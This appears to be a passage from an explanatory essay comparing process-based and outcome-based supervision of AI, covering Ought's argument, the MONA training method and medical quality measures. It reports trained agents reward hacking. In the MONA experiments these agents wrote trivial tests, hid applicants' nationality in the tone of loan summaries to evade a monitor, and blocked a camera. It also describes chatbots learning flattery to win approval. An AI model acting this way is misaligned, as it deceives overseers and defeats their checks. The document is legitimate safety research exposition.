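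An action's side effects can harm the goal without affecting the intermediate target, and this alone can make the two diverge. CAST involved no learning algorithm, and the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as doctors intended, but their side effects killed patients. Optimizing less aggressively or counting extra heartbeats more accurately would not have prevented those deaths. Developers can find such an effect only by measuring the outcome itself or by understanding how the action works.

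## Process-based supervision: judging the decision instead of its result

When the chatbot asks the user what her sister might have meant, an overseer can score the reply immediately by judging how it is likely to affect the user. This avoids the noise in the user's following year, but the score adds no information about that year beyond what the overseer already believes.

### Ought's argument

In 2022 Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published an influential case for this approach. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step. At the other, training adjusts the whole system to improve a final result. Trust in the James Webb Space Telescope was closer to the first end. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they trusted it because they understood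 its modules and the plan for deploying it.

The argument has five premises:

1. For some important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect.
2. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged or persuading them in short conversations.
3. People can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and can then demonstrate or judge each short task.
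4. A capable enough system that trains on an outcome measure will eventually game it, because no measure fully separates what is good from what seems good.
5. Once an approach is entrenched, developers find it hard to leave, and this is especially true of training on outcomes.

Ought concludes that developers should build process-based systems now, while either approach could still prevail.

The first premise describes diffuse goals well. The chatbot's developers can survey users after a year, but they will learn almost nothing about any one reply from the answers. The third premise is harder to satisfy. An overseer can split a review of medical studies into finding papers, checking whom each one studied, discarding the weak ones and combining the rest. The decision whether to take a user's side can't be split this way, because however the overseer breaks it up, one of the pieces is a prediction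 of how this person will react.

A reader objected to the fifth premise. Ought had suggested that a system could stay process-based if one component rejected any change that raised the overall score but made the parts harder to understand. The reader asked why anyone running a commercial system would keep such a component when the pressure to optimize for results is strong. The same reader thought that modular systems might survive because it is cheaper for many robot makers to share one general vision network. Another reply was that operators have their own reason for caution, because a system tuned only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions. The history of computer vision and language processing supports the objection, since Ought notes that both fields began with structured systems and that end-to-end training replaced them.

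A long process is also not always easier to check than a result. Someone who knows the goal a system pursues may predict its failures better than someone who has to read thousands of lines of rules.

Ought expects most systems to fall in between, and gives the example of a business adviser. A supervisor first picks out the actions that look good before their results are known. The system then uses a model's predictions of long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good. These predictions are an intermediate target, but they can do only limited harm because they affect only the choice among actions the supervisor already accepts.

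### MONA: foresight from the overseer

Judging each step does not prevent gaming if training also rewards the agent for what its steps lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that removes this second reward, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

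immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for everything that follows. Training then works one step at a time:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer scores it without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training credits the action with that score and the immediate reward, and with nothing that happens later.
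4. The agent moves to the next situation, where the process starts again.

Process-based supervision amounts to setting the discount factor to zero and using the overseer's judgement in place of a learned value function. Later rewards don't affect the update, so noise in them doesn't either. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if every step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an exploit requires at least two steps. Ordinary training gives an agent credit for an innocent-looking first step because it lets the second step earn reward, whereas MONA gives credit for the first step only if the overseer approves of it for other reasons.

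### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. The methods differed in whether they credited earlier steps with reward from later ones.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's reward depended on how many of these tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass them. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on the researchers' hidden tests.

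In the second environment, an agent reviewed loan applications. It rewrote each one without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The agent with ordinary training learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone. When the data marked a Welsh teacher's loan for approval, the agent described her income, which barely exceeded her expenses, as a healthy sign. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it emphasized how little money she had left. The monitor caught almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this agent's decisions became much less accurate, whereas the MONA agent's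 did not change. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent should push one block into the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects this. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward, but the MONA agent did not learn this. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it succeeded without cheating at some planning length.

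These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each run and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewritten text. The frozen copy used the hint in its decisions, so the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. They usually recommend that the overseer predict how useful the action will be without watching what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

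Handing the prediction to someone better informed can also lead the overseer to approve a trick without knowing it exists. If the loan office used a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up the applications that contained it.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as another example. With MONA, the chatbot's developers would not have to wait a year or deal with that year's noise, but the chatbot will still learn to flatter if overseers like flattering replies.

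The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed their approval would probably not have learned it. Silver and Sutton had this drawback in mind when they argued for rewards from the real world. Farquhar and colleagues accept it in exchange for safety, and in 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, whose mistakes people could still notice and correct.

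This drawback is smaller than it looks when the goal is diffuse. AlphaGo could discover its move because every game of Go ends in an exact result. An agent trained on users' wellbeing a year later would learn so little from each outcome that it would not discover an equivalent move either. Approval can also credit an action for its part in a joint effect that no single outcome would show. For example, an overseer can consider what would happen if every home delayed its heating, and approve each delay for its share of that effect, even if one delay alone would not cross any threshold.

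The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer can supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
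| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that rarely manages the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The run therefore cannot show whether learned approval is safe, though it shows that weak approval can leave an agent unable to do its job.

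### Does learning need feedback on each step?

Theorists have asked whether feedback on each step lets an agent learn from fewer runs, whatever it does for safety. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it makes little difference. Their method takes past runs for which only the total reward is known, uses least squares to estimate a reward for each step, and then trains as if those estimates were real. The number of runs it needs to estimate a policy's value to within *ε* grows as

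*H*³ × *C* × log|*R*| / *ε*²,

where *H* is the number of steps, |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, and *C* measures *coverage*. To find *C*, we take each situation and action, divide how often the new policy meets it by how often the old one did, and keep the largest ratio.

Errors in the estimated step rewards will make the fit poor even if they cancel within one run, because many runs pass through the same situation and then continue differently. If an overestimate before that point cancels an underestimate after it in one run, it will fail to cancel in others.

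The proof assumes that the old data covers everything the new policy does, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the total is the exact sum of fixed step rewards. "Little difference" also allows any polynomial factor in the number of steps, which can be large. Ren and Xie's bounds, for example, permitted a thousandfold difference with 1,000 decisions.

Two works from 2026 found large gaps under other assumptions. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a process such as a factory line or a chain of reasoning, where each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. Let *η* be the largest share of the statistical difference that survives a stage. At most *η*^*k* of the difference is left after *k* more stages, so the number of outcomes needed to evaluate a step grows at least as fast as 1/*η*^*k*. In one of Emadi's examples, a million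 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 stages before the end when *η* is 0.9, but only 32 stages when it is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes at 0.9 adds fewer than seven stages. Averaging several attempts from the same starting point helps only slightly, because it cannot remove the noise they share.

The second work, Guo's doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), studies a learner that must recognize whether a chain of reasoning is sound. Outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor that grows as *n*/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of steps. The factor is about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. This gap exists only if two ways of reasoning can give the same answers through different steps, because otherwise the answers already contain all the information in the step labels.

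Randomness within the chain also affects how many examples a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a fixed rule that produces each token from the ones before it. A learner that sees every token needs no more examples for a long chain than for a short one, provided the rule comes from a class of limited complexity. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) let each token be random, as it is in a real language model, and study how well a learner can predict the chance of each final token. For a chain of *M* tokens and an allowed error of *ε*, a learner that sees only the final token can, in the worst case, need about *M*/*ε* times as many examples as one that sees every token. With 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is a factor on the order of 10,000. For a simple rule that looks back at the last *d* tokens, the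 gap is roughly a factor of *d* when the chain has *d*² tokens.

The results are consistent. Guo notes that *n*/ln *n* falls within the polynomial factor that Jia and colleagues allow, and Emadi notes that their coverage measure grows exponentially in a process that blurs. Chen and colleagues, including all three researchers who proved the equivalence result, proved that a number of runs proportional to *H*³/*ε*² is enough to learn from totals when coverage is good, but that the two-step task described earlier requires exponentially many.

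### Which assumptions fit a faint outcome

The thermostat nearly meets the conditions of Jia and colleagues. It has only two actions, so the data can easily cover both, and total emissions are roughly a sum. Yet it can't learn from the total, because the weather and the power plants add noise that their model leaves out. Outside noise doesn't invalidate least squares, but it multiplies the number of runs required by a factor that no polynomial in the number of steps accounts for. A thermostat given the true saving from each delay could learn from one delay, while one given only the region's emissions would need 390 trillion days of each kind.

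Emadi's model fits the chatbot better, since the effects of a conversation may fade as other events intervene. If each week preserves at most 90 per cent of the statistical difference between a good and a bad reply, at most 0.4 per cent is left after a year. The developers then need at least 240 times as many users as they would if they measured the effect on the day of the conversation. Emadi states that the bound also covers noisy measurements of the final result.

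All these comparisons assume that feedback on steps is correct. For a diffuse goal, nobody can supply such feedback, so training relies on overseers' opinions instead. Suppose overseers prefer the better of two kinds of reply 60 per cent of the time. By the usual standards, about 200 independent judgements are enough to establish which kind they favour, compared with the 17 billion people per group needed to measure the outcome. But if overseers prefer the worse kind 60 per cent of the time, the same 200 judgements will train the chatbot to give worse replies.

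### From human labels to trained checkers

Researchers first tested step-by-step feedback for language models on mathematics. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023, trained models with people's judgements of individual steps in a solution. The 2023 study found that models trained this way to check solutions beat those trained only on final answers. But human labels are expensive, and developers soon looked for substitutes. One was to copy the judgements of a stronger model. Another was to let a model continue from each step many times and count the step as good if a continuation reached the right answer. This takes a lot of computing, and it can approve a wrong step because the model sometimes recovers from its mistakes.

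In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check solutions without using step labels. The model reads a solution, thinks, marks each step as right or wrong and then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward depends only on the verdict. Checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict, so training on verdicts also improves the checking. After training on 3,200 solutions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on a test of finding the first wrong step, up from 60.3. A published checker trained on human step labels scored 56.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

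The method works because in mathematics the steps nearly determine the result. Fan and colleagues prove that what the model's thinking reveals about the steps is at least

uncertainty about the result − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once the steps are known.

In mathematics, the last term is close to zero. The gains were smaller on tasks such as using software tools, where a good step does less to ensure a good result. The same Qwen model found the first error in 49.1 per cent of runs after training, up from 43.7 per cent.

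With a diffuse goal, the last term makes up almost all of the total. Suppose half the chatbot's users get good replies all year, half get poor ones, and the difference is worth 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing. Whether a user ends the year above median wellbeing is one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the quality of every reply she received removes about a ten-thousandth of it. Training a checker on such outcomes would do almost nothing to make it examine the replies, so the developers would still need overseers with opinions about what helps people.

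### Hospitals have tried both

Medicine has compared measures of outcome and process for decades. A hospital can count how many of its heart-attack patients die, or how many receive the treatments that trials have shown to save lives. In 1995 Mant and Hicks, in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, used large trials to estimate how much the best use of proven treatments would lower deaths at a typical district hospital, then calculated how many years of data it would take to detect a difference in care with each kind of measure. According to *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in the same issue of the *BMJ*, they compared two fictional hospitals that differed widely in their use of aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs and other established treatments. Even under ideal conditions, death rates were a poor guide to which hospital gave better care.

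Judging decisions can take far less data than judging their results, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate after a heart attack from 15 to 12 per cent, and one hospital gives it to 90 per cent of patients while another gives it to 60 per cent. Their death rates will be 12.3 and 13.2 per cent. Detecting that difference takes about 21,500 patients per hospital, while detecting the difference in prescribing takes about 30. If each hospital treats 500 such patients a year, comparing death rates takes 43 years of data and comparing prescribing takes about three weeks.

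For reasons like these, Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, called outcomes a blunt instrument for judging performance and argued for replacing them with process measures. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a 2022 survey of methods, adds that differences in patients' age and illness can distort death rates even after statistical adjustment, and that some outcomes, such as the return of a cancer, take years to appear. Process measures also make it easier to assign credit. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients*, a 2024 review, suggests that they can reflect one doctor's work, whereas outcomes reflect the whole team's. Chance and differences between patients also affect process measures, but less than they affect outcomes.

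The evidence that hospitals with better process scores have lower death rates is fairly weak. Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues found in 2006 that hospitals' process scores for heart-attack care explained little of the variation in their death rates. The 2007 review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* gathered 36 studies and found that even studies with the same design reached conflicting conclusions. For example, one study that used a checklist to review case notes found lower mortality at hospitals that followed recommended steps more closely, but another such study did not.

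A weak relationship between hospitals' prescribing rates and their death rates doesn't show that the treatments fail. In the example above, suppose the share of patients who get the drug varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This alone would make death rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If everything else makes them vary by 1.2 points, prescribing explains only 6 per cent of the variation in death rates, even though the drug works as well as it did in the trials.

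The weak relationship is more worrying for training, because much of what keeps patients alive may lie outside the checklist, such as noticing early that someone is getting worse. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) says that process measures are more sensitive to the quality of care, but that outcomes matter more in themselves and can reflect aspects of care that no checklist includes. A hospital can use the checklist safely if its staff also care about the rest, but an agent trained on the checklist alone has no reason to attend to anything else, like the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example who earns a bonus only for punctuality.

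### When approval becomes the goal

An agent trained on approval learns to act on its overseer's beliefs about consequences, so it passes the direction test only if those beliefs point the right way on average. Errors that differ between overseers cancel over many judgements, but errors they share do not. Before the CAST trial, reviewers grading patients' charts would have approved of the drugs that turned out to be deadly. Adding reviewers would have made the score more precise without correcting this error. Similarly, an overseer who judges a thermostat by average carbon intensity would approve of heating at the wrong hour.

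The best-policy test fails when the policy overseers prefer isn't the one that does the most good. With a diffuse goal this is nearly certain, because nobody knows the size of each effect well enough to rank policies correctly. The failure may be mild, as when overseers correctly believe that asking questions helps users but favour three questions where one would do.

The distance test is the hardest to pass because training reinforces whatever raises approval. Suppose overseers pick a reply 55 per cent of the time when it contains a phrase such as "I may be missing something", and the phrase does nothing for users. Fewer than 800 comparisons are enough to establish that preference, and a training run may use hundreds of thousands. The chatbot will learn to use the phrase and then pick up similar habits. Its replies will look increasingly careful to the overseers, but its judgement will stay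 the same. MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, although Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards. They also warn that asking the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it can make this kind of exploit more likely.

Developers can make it harder for a decision to look better than it is. Overseers can spend days researching a decision, since training does not need their scores immediately, and different overseers can look for different faults. These measures help catch mistakes that closer scrutiny would reveal. They would not have saved the patients in CAST, because careful experts had agreed that the treatment would help and were wrong.

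### Checking the overseers' beliefs

The best answer to the worry about shared errors is that beliefs about consequences can be tested, and one belief governs many decisions. CAST needed only about 1,500 patients and ten months to overturn a belief behind many prescriptions. Chart reviewers didn't have to work out which patients the drugs had killed. Once they knew the result, they could correct their judgement of every later prescription.

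Developers could treat overseers' beliefs in the same way. The simplest check compares users of the approved policy with a holdout group after a year. It can show whether the beliefs do good overall, but not which ones are wrong.

To find out, the developers have to vary the beliefs separately. Suppose the chatbot makes 1,000 decisions for each user in a year, and 20 beliefs govern 50 decisions each. One belief might be that asking about the other person's view helps more than sympathy alone. If following a belief instead of its opposite improves each decision by 0.00003 standard deviations, the total improvement over the year is 0.0015 standard deviations. The chatbot can follow each belief for a random half of users and its opposite for the rest, so one trial can test all 20. Even with a good baseline survey, the trial needs about 3.1 million users, or about 6 million if the developers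 apply a stricter standard because they are running 20 tests.

The largest services could run a trial of that size if millions of people will answer two surveys a year apart. Testing a single decision would take 2,500 times as many people. The trial needs fewer because the developers assume that all 50 decisions under a belief have similar effects. If questions help some users and harm others, the trial measures only the average effect.

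The check also requires someone to think to test the belief and be willing to act against it for half the users, which is difficult when all the experts agree. Large harms may make it unethical to continue the trial. The chatbot must also not change much in the meantime. A trial may show that last year's questions helped, but after another year of training for approval, the chatbot may ask questions mainly because overseers like them.

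Revising beliefs also reintroduces the flaws of the outcome measure, though it is still much safer than rewarding the agent for outcomes directly, because the agent gains nothing by influencing next year's beliefs. Suppose the questionnaire scores flattered users 0.001 standard deviations too high, and one of the 20 beliefs favours flattery that does them no good. The trial of 6 million users would have about a one-in-three chance of finding this belief beneficial. If the developers repeat the trial each year, they will more likely than not endorse flattery within two years. They can reduce the risk by also using a measure that flattery would not affect, such as whether the user and her sister are speaking again.
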